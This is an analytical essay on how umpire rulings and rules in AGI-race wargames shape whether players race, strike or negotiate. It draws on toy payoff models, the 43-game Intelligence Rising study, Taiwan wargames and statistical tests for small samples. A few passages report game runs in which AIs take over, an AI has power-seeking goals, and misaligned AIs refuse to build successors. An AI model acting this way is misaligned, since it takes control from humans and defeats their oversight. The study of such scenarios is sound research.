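Suppose, with invented figures, that the world has 100 units of AI computing power and Taiwan makes three more each month. Taiwan would need about 33 months to make as much as the world already has. If missiles destroy 80 units and Taiwan's output is unchanged, it would need less than seven months to match the remaining 20. A state that received all of Taiwan's chips could then soon overtake one that had kept most of the surviving data centres.

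Small changes to the ruling make a large difference. If air defences save half of the threatened data centres, 60 units remain, and a month's output adds only 5%. New chips also need buildings, cooling and electricity, which the missiles may have destroyed. If the survivors can install only half of the new chips, the 15% becomes 7.5%. If the strikes start a war around Taiwan, the output could fall to zero. The umpire has to rule on all of this before the players can sensibly decide whether to defend Taiwan, bargain over it or attack it.

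The same shift could happen without missiles if a much more efficient AI design needed a new kind of chip. Most of the old stock would lose its value, and whoever made the new chips would gain the influence that Taiwan gained in the game.

### Drones, missile defences and submarines

Autonomous forces take time to build even after AGI has designed them, but the usual shortcut in wargames is to skip that delay. Suppose AGI designs an excellent drone in a week, the leader's factories can build 1,000 a month, and an offensive needs 12,000. The leader must then wait a year for enough drones. If the laggard captures one after four months and learns to jam it, the leader will have built 4,000 and may need a new design. AGI could produce that design quickly too, but the factories would still have to change over. Curry notes that aircraft, tanks and drones all took years of state investment to mature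 as weapons. An umpire who wants AGI to be faster than that should say which part of the delay it removes.

Missile defence has to work almost perfectly against nuclear weapons, because a single warhead can destroy a city. The table gives the chance that no warhead gets through, assuming each interception is independent.

| Chance of stopping each warhead | 20 warheads | 100 warheads |
|---|---|---|
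| 90% | 12% | Less than 0.01% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

An AI that raises the interception rate from 90% to 99% cuts the share of warheads that get through from 10% to 1%. The leader would still probably lose at least one city to an attack with 100 warheads, but it may begin to think it is safe against 20, which might be all the laggard has left after a first strike. The ruling on missile defence therefore depends on an earlier ruling about how many weapons the first strike destroys. The interceptions also may not be independent, since one good decoy could fool the whole system.

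Submarines are the main reason to expect that some weapons would survive. If the leader's AI has an independent 90% chance of tracking each submarine, it has a 90% chance of tracking the only one a state has at sea, but only a 43% chance of tracking all eight if a state has eight at sea. If the tracking relies on one new method that either works everywhere or fails everywhere, the chance of tracking all eight could also be close to 90%. The leader would then still have to sink them before any could fire. Umpires have little information on which to base a ruling because, as Burns and colleagues note, secrecy restricts rulings on anti-submarine warfare even in military games.

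### Would nuclear deterrence survive?

Researchers disagree about whether AI will make nuclear forces easier to find. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that better sensors and more accurate weapons were already making these forces easier to find and destroy. On that view, an AI that combines data from satellites, drones and underwater microphones continues an existing trend. Edward Geist, in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023), thinks AI may help the side that is hiding at least as much, because it can also produce decoys and false signals. The outcome depends on whether AI improves searching faster than it improves deception. An umpire who gives the leader's AI a bonus for finding submarines, but gives the laggard's AI no bonus for hiding them, is assuming that AI helps the searcher more.

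Schneider is more worried about what national leaders believe. She thinks cyberattacks that make people distrust their data pose the greatest risk of escalation. In *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability* (Texas National Security Review, 2026), she warns that this risk grows as surveillance networks rely more on AI. The laggard could fear that the leader is able to destroy its weapons even if the leader is not. An umpire should therefore decide separately what the AI can do and what each side's intelligence services report it can do.

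The laggard can also prepare for an attack in advance. In the game run by Schneider and colleagues, many teams that knew their nuclear command system was vulnerable planned to let lower-ranking commanders launch, or to automate the launch. One team told its commanders to retaliate if an enemy successfully attacked the command system, even without a nuclear strike. If the laggard has given such an order, the leader could set off the launch it was trying to prevent, even if its AI performs perfectly and cuts off the laggard's president.

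## Do the umpire's choices decide whether players race, strike or negotiate?

An umpire's rulings on cyberattacks, economic growth and nuclear forces determine how much the laggard will lose if the leader gets AGI first, and what the laggard can still do about it. If AGI makes the leader unbeatable and data centres are easy to destroy, a laggard that attacks may only be responding sensibly to the umpire's assumptions. The rulings strongly influence which option looks best, but they don't decide what players do, because players often misjudge or ignore their incentives.

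### A laggard with four choices

A small model with invented numbers illustrates the sceptic's argument. The laggard expects the leader to finish an AGI soon. It can attack the leader's data centres, offer a deal that restrains both sides, race to catch up, or wait. The umpire's rulings supply four probabilities:

- *d* is the chance that the leader's advantage becomes decisive if the laggard waits;
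- *s* is the chance that a strike prevents this;
- *v* is the chance that a deal prevents it;
- *r* is the chance that racing prevents it.

If a decisive defeat counts as a loss of 1, the laggard loses 0.3 by striking, mainly through retaliation, 0.1 in concessions by making a deal, and 0.05 in money by racing. If it waits, its expected loss is *d*. A strike, a deal and racing remove fractions *s*, *v* and *r* of that expected loss, so their gains over waiting are *ds* − 0.3, *dv* − 0.1 and *dr* − 0.05. The table compares four sets of rulings, all with *r* at 0.2.

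| Rulings | *d* | *s* | *v* | Strike | Deal | Race | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is usually decisive and strikes often work | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | +0.24 | +0.17 | +0.13 | Strike |
| The same, but data centres are well protected | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.03 | +0.17 | +0.13 | Deal |
| The same, but deals are also easier to break | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.03 | +0.08 | +0.13 | Race |
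| As in the first row, but AGI is seldom decisive | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.18 | −0.04 | −0.01 | Wait |

The laggard has the same aims and good judgement in every row. Changing the ruling on *d* alone can make any of the four choices the best one. With *s* and *v* as in the first row, the laggard should wait if *d* is below 0.25, race if it is between 0.25 and 0.5, seek a deal if it is between 0.5 and about 0.67, and strike if it is higher.

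The umpire also sets the costs. In the second row, a strike isn't worth its cost of 0.3. But if the umpire decides that the leader can't trace the attack, and the cost falls to 0.05, the strike has a net gain of 0.22 and becomes the best choice again.

### Experts disagree about the numbers

Designers have to get these numbers from people who disagree. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers, James Fearon argues that AGI won't end the great powers' vulnerability to each other's nuclear weapons. An umpire who agrees would set *d* low, and the laggard could wait without much risk.

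The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* takes nearly the opposite view. It predicts that the winner will keep its monopoly almost indefinitely and the loser won't survive as a competitor, and concludes that both sides must race, even with an AGI they know to be unsafe. In the model, even with a high *d*, racing is best only if strikes and deals seldom work. If *d* is 1 and the other numbers stay as in the first row, a strike gains 0.3 and racing only 0.15.

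Strikes may seldom work. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that threats to sabotage a rival's AI aren't credible, and proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. An umpire could represent his view with a lower *s* or a larger penalty for striking, and either would make a deal look better by comparison.

In the Perry World House collection, Sarah Kreps worries more about the long period before AGI when nobody knows where the race stands. She argues that faster development could make the contest more stable. In a game, the umpire largely controls how long that period lasts by setting the pace of progress and deciding what each side's spies report.

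Players also bring their own estimates. In RAND's Two Moonshots exercises, everyone had the same script, but players who expected the first country with AGI to gain a lasting advantage were more willing to obstruct China. This fits the model only if *d* is the player's estimate rather than the umpire's.

### When the leader chooses too

The model treats the leader only as a target, although the leader also decides whether to race, attack or negotiate. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) models both sides, as the United States and China. It starts from a prisoner's dilemma, which *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (RAND, 2025) traces to RAND's work in the 1950s. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. In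 Root's version, the two economies grow fastest if both countries cooperate, but both choose sabotage.

Root then adds "wonder weapons" from AGI breakthroughs, repeated play, and the option of striking first, each of which makes the rivalry worse. The result for repeated play is surprising, because in textbook versions repetition can help cooperation by letting each side punish cheating later. Cooperation becomes possible only when he adds dangers that build up over time, such as misuse, proliferation or AI that doesn't do what its makers intended.

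A simple example shows why a shared danger matters so much. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* describes a nuclear arms race in which building weapons costs 1, and a side that builds alone takes 2 from its rival. Suppose that any building, by either side, also creates a danger that costs both sides 1.5. One side's results are then:

| Choice | Rival holds back | Rival builds | Rival holds back, with danger | Rival builds, with danger |
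|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −2 | 0 | −3.5 |
| Build | +1 | −1 | −0.5 | −2.5 |

Without the danger, each side does better by building, whatever its rival does. Once the penalty for the danger exceeds 1, the game becomes what game theorists call a stag hunt, in which each side should build if it expects the other to build and hold back if it expects the other to hold back.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the race to superintelligence is closer to this second kind of game, which it calls a trust dilemma. It assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. On those assumptions, it argues, a race makes a great-power war, a loss of control over the AI and damage to liberal democracy more likely, so states should prefer to cooperate. The paper and the Lowy Institute therefore start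 from a similarly high *d* but reach different conclusions. Much of the disagreement is about whether states would fear the technology more than they fear losing the race.

In Intelligence Rising, the facilitator sets the odds for the roll that decides whether an advanced AI is safe, and those odds influence whether teams race. If a safe result is nearly certain, the teams face something close to a prisoner's dilemma. If a safe result is unlikely, they have a good reason to hold back, provided they trust each other.

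### What happened in 43 games

The most extensive evidence from actual play comes from the study of 43 games of Intelligence Rising, totalling almost 200 hours. Alexander Saeri, the only author who hadn't run the games, gave each of the three facilitators a summary of their own records. The facilitators separately listed what they had learned, then sorted their answers into twelve groups of recurring patterns in a discussion that Saeri led.

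Racing was among the most common things players did. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that technology companies almost always raced when all their research was public. In most games states also competed through companies, for example by funding them or buying their services, and in a large minority of games states raced each other directly. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI on the same final turn.

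Teams also formed national blocs. The players running the Chinese government and a Chinese company usually sat together and planned as one team, although the facilitators had introduced them as separate teams and hadn't told them to cooperate. American companies usually sided with their government too, but were more likely to deceive it.

Few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly, and at least one party usually cheated on those agreements. In "quite a few" games, the trailing bloc attacked to stop the leader from finishing. Players used nuclear weapons in a few games. Facilitators never saw a military conflict improve the outcome, because the fighting destroyed data centres, killed researchers and gave the survivors a reason to hurry.

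No team delayed releasing the most advanced AI because of immediate safety concerns, even though the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. Some groups paused development at an earlier stage, and their games often ended better.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues list a relevant rule or part of the game beside most of these patterns, which makes it easier to see where the design may have contributed:

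| Pattern | Related rule |
|---|---|
| Companies outpace governments | New AI products create "concerns" that governments must use actions to reduce |
| The side that is behind attacks | Teams can win by building safe AGI or by getting far ahead in one kind of power |
| Agreements break down | The facilitator may secretly ask each party whether it will comply |
| American policy changes abruptly | A dice roll, adjusted for events, decides a US election every two turns |
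| Global stability falls | The stability score drops when players leave concerns unaddressed |

A rule can be related to what players do without causing it. But Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments regulated early or planned for new developments. In most games, companies did race ahead. Government teams could have prevented this, so the result isn't quite circular. Still, because the designers made racing the default, the result is weaker evidence about real governments than it would be in a game without that default.

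The players also decided whether to cheat on an agreement. Being asked in secret about cheating could have given them the idea, but it can't by itself explain why so many agreements failed, because the facilitator also asked teams whether they wanted to delay for safety and none did. The teams may have cheated because they thought they would gain from it, or because they expected the others to cheat.

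Agreements can also fail often even if most players are honest. If four parties sign and each has an independent 16% chance of cheating, at least one will cheat about half the time. With two parties, the figure is 29%. A designer who adds companies to a treaty therefore makes it more likely to fail, even if each company's chance of cheating stays the same.

### How far to trust the study

All the study's evidence comes from the three facilitators, who designed the game and helped write the paper. For the 26 games that had no record form, they relied on memory and some client reports. The paper mostly gives frequencies in words, such as "often" or "a few", so readers can't calculate how many games ended in a race, a strike or a deal.

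Most players already had an interest in AI. In at least 25 games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about catastrophic risks from AI. Players with that background may have come expecting a race and a disaster.

Eight games were fully remote, one took place in Singapore, and the rest were in Europe or the United States. The players, mostly Americans and Europeans, were much more comfortable playing Western governments and companies than Chinese ones. In the study's games, China behaved more predictably than the United States and took safety at least as seriously, but this finding mainly reflects how these players imagined China.

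The study also had no comparison group playing under different rules, so it can't show how the same players would have behaved if, say, AGI had been less decisive or strikes less likely to work.

### Three rulings in one game

Players have described the online game in which Alphabet broke an international agreement by pursuing AGI. Three rulings in that game affected the choice between fighting and negotiating.

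The first ruling came during a clash near Taiwan, in which each side sank one of the other's ships. The game master ruled that AI talks couldn't continue that round, and the player running China backed down. The ruling had given China another reason not to fight, because fighting would mean losing the agreement.

Later, when Alphabet openly pursued AGI, China's player was considering only anonymous cyberattacks. The game master privately mentioned that other countries would condone military force, and China then attacked Alphabet's headquarters with conventional weapons as well. In terms of the model, the game master had reduced the downside of a strike just before the player chose one. The remark may have been a fair judgement about world opinion, but it probably changed the course of the game.

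The American players then offered to submit to Chinese leadership to prevent a catastrophe. The game master gave this a very low chance of success because the United States had a populist president by then, and the roll failed. The Americans instead defended Alphabet while it rolled for AGI. Another game master might have given the offer an even chance, and the game could have ended in a deal.

### Two runs with opposite endings

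Thomas Kwa's two runs of the AI Futures Project's exercise ended in opposite ways. In a scenario similar to one called "Plan A", the American government was more worried about AI, and more competent, than the organisers expect. It led an international agreement to pause development for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. The AIs won easily in "Optimal China", where the Chinese government was the worried and competent one and considered both human extinction and American dominance unacceptable.

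Kwa attributes the difference to bargaining power. The United States will probably still win the race if it proposes a pause and the talks fail, though with some risk that AI takes over. China therefore has reason to accept almost any deal that gives it a share of the benefits. When China proposes the pause, it has little to offer an American government that expects to win anyway. In the second run, it couldn't even persuade economic partners such as Brazil, which feared opposing the United States, to support its counterproposal.

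The designers created this imbalance by giving the United States more computing power and influence, which is realistic but still a choice. In the model, the imbalance gives the laggard a low *v*. If *v* falls to 0.1 while *d* is 0.9, a deal is slightly worse than waiting, however much the laggard wants one.

The exercise starts about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time to catch up or build a coalition. Daniel Kokotajlo thinks China could have played more boldly. He would like to see whether a Chinese team could win by pushing harder for a deal from the start. If he is right, the ending depended partly on the players' caution.

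Two runs aren't enough to separate these explanations. The AI in the second run also had power-seeking goals, which its player had drawn from a set, and a luckier draw might have saved the humans without any agreement. But the comparison suggests that a designer can change the outcome before the umpire makes any rulings, by deciding which government is worried about AI.

### What counts as winning

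Victory conditions can push players towards conflict even if the AI's powers stay the same. In Intelligence Rising, a three-point lead in one kind of power can win the game. In the online game, China started with five points of cyber power and the United States with four. China's player had planned to concentrate on AI, but switched to cyber power at the start of the first round, partly because of the three-point rule.

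China later came close to a winning lead. To stop China, the American team agreed to ignore Alphabet's research on autonomous cyber weapons, even though their agreement prohibited it. Alphabet used the opportunity to pursue AGI. The agreement therefore collapsed partly because of how the game kept score.

The same rule makes one of the study's findings harder to interpret. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that large gaps in military or cyber power between the American and Chinese blocs were destabilising. That is plausible in the real world, but in this game a team with a large lead in either is about to win, so its rivals would have a reason to attack even if they didn't expect it to use its weapons.

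How much players value a rival's victory also affects how much risk they accept. Suppose a rival will safely build AGI next turn unless another team builds it first. If that team scores 1 for winning and 0 for everything else, it should gamble on its own AGI however unsafe it is, because losing to the rival and building an unsafe AGI both score 0. If a rival's safe victory is worth 0.8, the team should gamble only if its own system has more than an 80% chance of being safe.

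One of the American players said afterwards that he wished he had recognised sooner that another team's victory was better than everyone losing. He wanted a version of the game in which all the teams could win together. A designer could add that option without changing the technology, and it might make deals much more common.

### What players may do

The list of permitted actions also matters. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States become more resilient and better able to counter AI-enabled military threats, so that it can avoid disaster whatever course AGI takes. Players cannot choose this strategy in a game that only lets them race, strike or negotiate.

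A laggard could do something similar. Suppose that protecting its networks, dispersing its forces and securing its nuclear command lowers its payoff by 0.1 but halves *d* from 0.9 to 0.45. Its net gain over waiting is then 0.35, compared with 0.24 from a strike in the first row of the model. If the game doesn't offer this option and no player thinks of it, the laggard may attack only because the designer left it out.

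Free-form actions reduce this problem, but limiting how many a player can take creates another. If a government in Intelligence Rising uses one of its two policy actions to negotiate a treaty and the other to set up inspections, it has none left that turn to deal with unemployment or an election. An attack might take only one action. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that players rarely gave priority to audits of AI companies, even though deception was common. The players may have underestimated the danger, but they could also have been reluctant to use up their limited actions.

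Rules about secrecy affect deals too. If the facilitator resolves some research in private, a team can sign a treaty and continue the work. If all research is public, cheating is harder, but a company can see exactly how close its competitors are. A designer who wants to study trust has to decide how much each team can see, which affects how much trust is reasonable.

### When players don't follow their incentives

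None of these rules can make players respond correctly, because umpires often keep the odds secret and players have to guess. In the first row of the model, a strike is the best choice only if its chance of success is above about 52%. If the umpire sets the chance at 60% but a player guesses 50%, the player will prefer a deal even though a strike would be better.

Alphabet's player made a more serious mistake in the online game. Companies outside the game's four teams had continued research on AI capabilities without being punished, so China's attack shocked him. He had also wanted to do the research in secret, but hadn't understood how secret actions worked. A designer who looked only at the incentives would have expected Alphabet to be more careful.

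Players also follow their idea of a role. The Chinese government and company teams acted together without being told to, because their players thought that was how China works. One of the American players in the online game wasn't sure whether to imitate a real administration or play an idealist who had got into government, so he switched between the two. His early support for cooperation came from his own values, since the game offered no reward for it. Similarly, in almost every game in the study, at least one team promoted AI safety, although Gruetzemacher and colleagues admit that some may have done it to gain influence.

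Players also make moves that no ruling anticipated. While redrafting the agreement, China's player left out a line committing China not to hack anyone and to give up a point of cyber power. His American counterpart was in a hurry and signed without noticing. In a run of the AI Futures exercise, misaligned AIs refused to build more powerful successors because they didn't expect to control them. The umpire hadn't made either move the obvious choice.

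But most inventions still need the umpire's approval to work. The missing line took effect as soon as the other side signed, whereas the American offer to submit to China failed because the game master gave it poor odds. Players have much more freedom when they act on each other directly, by persuading, deceiving or trusting another team, than when their plan depends on what a machine, a missile or an electorate will do.

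The large experiment on cyber weapons and nuclear crises gives a rough idea of how strongly a written assumption can influence people. In its more intense crisis, teams with the card were about 50 percentage points more likely to plan to use a cyber weapon, but almost one in five of them chose not to use it, even though they were told it would probably work.

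## How can a designer tell whether the players or the umpire produced the result?

The experiment on cyber weapons and nuclear crises could measure the effect of a card because some teams had the card and others didn't. Most AGI games don't allow this comparison. Thomas Kwa's two runs of the AI Futures exercise, for example, differed in several ways. To find out how much the umpire contributed, a designer has to change either the umpire or one assumption and keep everything else as similar as possible.

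### Change one assumption and play again

*The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023) describes a wargame about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2026. The team ran it 24 times for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research organisation in Washington. Fixed rules decided the fighting, so the same attack had the same odds in every run. The team played a base case three times with the assumptions it thought most likely, then changed some of those assumptions.

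The base case assumed that the JASSM-ER, an American cruise missile for attacking targets on land, also had some ability to hit ships. Public documents don't make clear whether it can hit moving ships. This matters because the United States would have about 3,650 of these missiles in 2026, but only about 450 of the version designed to sink ships. The table compares the base case runs with the runs in which the team changed only that assumption.

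| JASSM-ER | Decisive Chinese defeat | Stalemate, trending against China |
|---|---|---|
| Can hit ships | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Can't hit ships | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The invasion did better when the team added at least three more assumptions that favoured China. Some of those runs ended with Chinese forces holding damaged ports and airports, but China still didn't win any of them. To find out what China would need to win despite American intervention, the team then built a scenario in which Japan stayed neutral and American bombers were ineffective, and China won. A designer of an AGI game could do the same by changing the AI's powers until the laggard no longer wants to attack.

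Cancian and colleagues also published a scorecard that rates the importance of 25 assumptions. With only 24 runs, most of which changed several assumptions at once, they couldn't have measured each effect separately, so they had to judge from the play which changes had mattered. Fixed rules made this easier. For instance, better American fighters made little difference because about 90% of the aircraft lost were destroyed on the ground. The scorecard has no entry for cyberattacks, although the team had little evidence about their effects and assumed they were moderately effective.

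The players had more influence on American aircraft losses than on whether the invasion failed, which depended largely on the assumptions. In the runs with assumptions that favoured China, the United States lost between 90 and 774 aircraft. Cancian and colleagues attribute this range mainly to the American teams' strategies, since aggressive teams rushed aircraft to bases near Taiwan, where Chinese missiles destroyed them.

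But nobody in this game could choose peace. CSIS's later game about a blockade of Taiwan had the same problem. According to the copy of its report on The Republic of Agora (2025), 21 runs used a grid of scenarios in which the designers had set how far each side would escalate. The designer of an AGI game who wants to know whether an assumption leads to war has to let the players decide whether to fight.

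### Draw the assumption at random

If a designer gives the strong AI to a group of officials and the weak AI to a group of researchers, any difference in the groups' behaviour could come from the people. Choosing at random which groups get the strong AI and which get the weak one solves this problem, provided there are enough groups.

In *Evidence of the unthinkable*, Reddie and Goldblum (2023) used this method with SIGNAL, an online game in which three players each run an invented country and compete for resources and territory over five rounds. Two of the countries have nuclear weapons, and the game's rules settle every action without an umpire. In 209 games, the nuclear countries had only high-yield weapons. In the other 216, they also had "tailored" ones, with a small blast or an electromagnetic pulse. Some strategists fear that leaders would be more willing to use tailored weapons than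 high-yield ones.

Players used nuclear weapons in about 73% of games in both groups. The odds of nuclear use were 2% higher with the tailored weapons, which could easily be chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 33% lower to 57% higher, so a fairly large effect is still possible even after 425 games. When Reddie and Goldblum left out the final round, in which nobody has to fear retaliation, the odds were 24% higher, but that could be chance too.

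They also put the question to 208 people in a survey about similar crises. The share who recommended using nuclear weapons rose from about 33% to 64% when the tailored weapons were available, far more than chance would explain. The same assumption had a large effect in a questionnaire and little or none in a game. Nobody knows exactly why. The designer of an AGI game should test an assumption in the format the real exercise will use, because a card that strongly influences a two-hour discussion might matter much less in a game with scores.

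SIGNAL's players came from a university laboratory's pool of volunteers and an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Senior American officials behaved very differently in the Cold War games that Reid Pauly studied. He told the Naval War College forum that they were reluctant to use nuclear weapons even when it would have given them an advantage. The comparison suggests that the choice of players and rules can matter more than the weapon they are given, but it doesn't show that officials are more careful than other people, because the rules and the stakes also differed.

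### What a few runs can show

Online experiments can reach hundreds of games, such as the 394 in Booth and Reddie's 2026 study of threats. An AGI exercise with officials may have only a dozen runs, so its designer needs to know how much of the result could be due to chance alone.

Suppose the laggard attacks in five of six runs with a strong AI and one of six with a weak AI. If the AI's strength made no difference, the six runs with attacks would be split between the two groups by chance. There are 924 ways to choose which six of the 12 runs have attacks. Of these, 37 put five or six in the strong-AI group (36 with five and one with six), and another 37 put five or six in the weak-AI group. The chance of a split at least this uneven is therefore 74/924, or about 8%.

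This calculation is called Fisher's exact test, and it gives p = 0.08. Many researchers want a figure below 0.05 before they treat a difference as more than luck. A 5–1 split narrowly misses that standard, even though it looks overwhelming to anyone who watched the games.

The same test gives p = 1 for the missile comparison in the Taiwan game. Even if China had suffered a decisive defeat in all three runs with one assumption and in none of the runs with the other, p would have been 0.10. The numbers of defeats alone therefore cannot show whether the missile matters. The argument that it does relies on the mechanism, which is that the American side took longer to sink the Chinese fleet without these missiles. That is a good argument for a game with published rules, but it would be much weaker if an umpire had estimated each result.

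Small samples can also hide a real effect. Suppose laggards with a strong AI would attack five times in six, and those with a weak AI once in six. A designer with six runs of each has only a 38% chance of getting a p-value below 0.05, so failing to get one is poor evidence that the assumption doesn't matter.

### Why one umpire's runs aren't independent

Running a game more times reduces the effect of luck, but not the effect of an umpire who is wrong about AI in every run. The extra runs, like repeated runs of a RAND script, provide no evidence about whether a real attack would work.

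The umpire's view of AI can also affect what every group of players chooses to do. Suppose the designer wants to know how often laggards attack, averaged over all the umpires who might reasonably run the game. Say the rate typically varies by 20 percentage points between umpires, and luck and differences between groups add another 50 points of variation to a single run. If *k* umpires share *n* runs equally, the typical error in the estimate is the square root of 20²/*k* + 50²/*n* percentage points.

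| Umpires | Runs in total | Typical error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 22 |
| 1 | 240 | 20 |
| 6 | 24 | 13 |

Running the game ten times as often with the same umpire barely reduces the error, while dividing 24 runs among six umpires cuts it by about 40%. But a designer can't use the formula to detect a mistake that all six umpires make.

Fixed rules have this problem too, because every run repeats their assumptions. Cancian and colleagues write that before the 1991 Gulf War, the results of American games depended heavily on whether the designers thought the long war with Iran had hardened or exhausted Iraq's army. The models were based on the army's apparent strength and predicted American casualties several orders of magnitude above the real number, and running them again would have produced much the same prediction.

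### Checking the umpire's rulings

A designer who can't run the game more times can have a second umpire rule on the same actions without seeing the first umpire's rulings. The second umpire needs to know the state of the game before each action. Both umpires should give a probability before anyone rolls dice, because otherwise a lucky roll could look like a disagreement between them.

If the umpires only rule on whether each action succeeds, they will agree on some actions by chance. Suppose two umpires agree on 30 of 40 actions, and each rules that 60% succeed. They would agree on about 21 even if their rulings were unrelated, so 30 shows less agreement than it seems to. The designer should also look at which rulings they disagree on, because one disagreement about whether the training cluster survives matters more than ten about press statements.

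Epstein's AI judges did something similar when they ruled twice on the same actions, and some of the game's findings changed as a result. But the later actions all came from a fixed script. In a real game, if the second umpire had saved the cluster on turn two, the leader might not have given the orders the umpire judges on turn four.

A designer can test whether the players or the umpire produced the result by replaying the game from the turning point. Burns and colleagues report a case from Pauly's research in which a replay would have been useful. In one of the few Cold War games in which players used nuclear weapons, the team playing the Soviet Union had written an order for a pre-emptive strike as a contingency. The organisers carried it out without asking the team again. A forum participant suggested that this procedure could have caused the nuclear strike, because drafting a strike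 order is much easier than giving it.

To test this, the organisers could have stopped at that moment and asked the team whether it still wanted to strike. They could also have given the record up to that point to several new groups, executed the order automatically for half of them, and asked the other half to confirm it. The original players would be less useful for a replay because they already know how the game ended, but new players haven't spent hours building the grudges and promises that may have led to the order.

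A designer could replay the moment in the online game of Intelligence Rising when the game master mentioned that other countries would condone military force against Alphabet. If new groups playing China attack just as often without the remark as with it, the remark probably made little difference.

Second umpires and replays both depend on a good record. Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues write in *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL* that wargames have often been one-offs and may lack rigorous data collection. Even the careful Taiwan study counts 19 runs with pessimistic assumptions in one place and 18 in another. A published list of runs would show which count is right.

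A log of rulings needs only a few lines for each action. For an attack on the training cluster, it might read:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Order | Laggard disables the leader's main cluster by cyberattack, turn 2 |
| Chance and reason | 40%; the AI is good at finding flaws, but the controls are on a separate network |
| Roll | 37 out of 100, so the attack succeeds |
| Effect and reason | Nine months offline; replacement transformers are scarce |
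| What players heard | The leader hears of an equipment failure; the laggard hears that the attack worked |
| Other rulings considered | Two weeks offline, if the leader has spare parts |

An engineer who has never seen the game could dispute the nine months. A reader can also see that the attack would have failed if the umpire had set the chance at 35%. The umpire should write down the reasons during play, because once they know how the game ended, they may remember better reasons than the ones they had.

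### A design for an AGI game

A fairly simple experiment could test two of the most important assumptions together. The laggard's AI would have either a 20% or a 60% chance of disabling the leader's cluster, and the leader would be either three or twelve months ahead, which makes four versions of the game. Players would receive the figures as their intelligence services' estimates and wouldn't know that other versions exist.

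The designer runs each version ten times, for 40 runs. Each run counts in two comparisons, one between 20 runs with a weak AI and 20 with a strong one, and the other between 20 runs with a short lead and 20 with a long one. If laggards attack in 25% of runs on one side of a comparison and 75% on the other, the experiment has about an 83% chance of getting a p-value below 0.05. With six runs of each version, that chance is 61%. Detecting a smaller difference, such as 40% against 60%, would take more than 200 runs.

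In RAND's two-hour format, with 12 players in each run (six for each state), the experiment needs 480 players and 960 player hours. RAND's 52 exercises used more than 1,400 player hours in about a year, so a large organisation could manage this. An umpire and a notetaker for each run add 160 hours, not counting preparation. At two runs a day, the experiment takes 20 working days. The 480 players provide only 40 observations, one per run, because people who have spent two hours persuading each other don't decide independently.

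Some details would make the results easier to interpret:

- Five umpires each run every version twice, so that a strict umpire affects all four versions equally.
- The designer draws the order of the versions at random, in sets of four, so that news about AI during the experiment doesn't affect one version more than the others.
- The notetaker records whether the laggard orders an attack, offers a deal or keeps racing before the umpire rules on the order.

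The first decision is the best measure of the players' own choices, because the umpire hasn't ruled on anything yet. Later decisions show how the rulings and the players' choices build on each other. A two-hour game probably allows only two turns, since two teams need time to negotiate.

The two levels should differ by about as much as informed people's estimates do, and those estimates can differ widely even for a weapon that engineers have tested. Tests before the Vietnam War suggested that the American AIM-7 air-to-air missile would hit its target 71% of the time, but Cancian and colleagues report that its kill rate in combat was 9%. A designer who compared 65% with 75% would have used two values far above the combat rate.

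A clear result would show how much players' choices depend on whether the figure is 20% or 60%, and so whether it is worth paying engineers to find out which is closer to the truth, since the experiment can't show that. With only ten runs of each version, it would also be poor at showing whether a strong AI matters more when the lead is long.

### Do wargames need these tests?

Many wargamers would say that this concern is misplaced. Pellegrino told the Naval War College forum that observers should concentrate on players' decisions instead of adjudicated results. A 2024 preprint, *Might Wargaming be Another Instance Where "Anything You Can Do, AI Can Do Better"?*, treats wargames as thought experiments and argues that a game is valid if players' decisions faithfully reflect how they understand the situation. Different people understand it differently, so a valid game can produce different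 decisions when it is played again.

On this view, if five groups attack and one doesn't, the designer should ask the sixth group why it didn't instead of calculating a p-value. Without the repetition, the 480 people in the experiment could have explored 40 different crises, and one of those might have revealed a danger that nobody had considered.

This is a good defence of games whose only product is better-informed players. But the players' decisions still depend partly on the rulings they have heard. According to the same preprint, without rules set in advance, outcomes depend on chance or the whim of the facilitators and adjudicators.

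People outside the game also use its results. A paper by Defense Priorities, a think tank that writes about American military policy, cites the Taiwan wargame for the conclusion that "the United States and Taiwan could successfully defend the island". The paper calls that outcome conceivable, then raises doubts. The quotation omits the fact that the base case gave the United States thousands of missiles that might not be able to hit ships.

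Cancian and colleagues drew policy advice from the runs themselves, and recommended making long-range anti-ship missiles the top procurement priority. In CSIS's *Report Launch* for the blockade game, Mark Cancian said one purpose of its 26 runs was to inform decision-makers. The Pentagon's wargames also influence policy and strategy, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, although the public can't see the assumptions in the classified ones.

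Pauly warned the forum against using wargame outcomes to make predictions. Designers can't control how others use their work, but they can make misuse easier to spot by publishing their assumptions. Anyone who doubts the Taiwan result can look up what the team assumed about the missile and what happened when it changed that assumption. An official who reads that "most laggards attacked" in an AGI game needs to know at least what chance of success the umpire gave those attacks.
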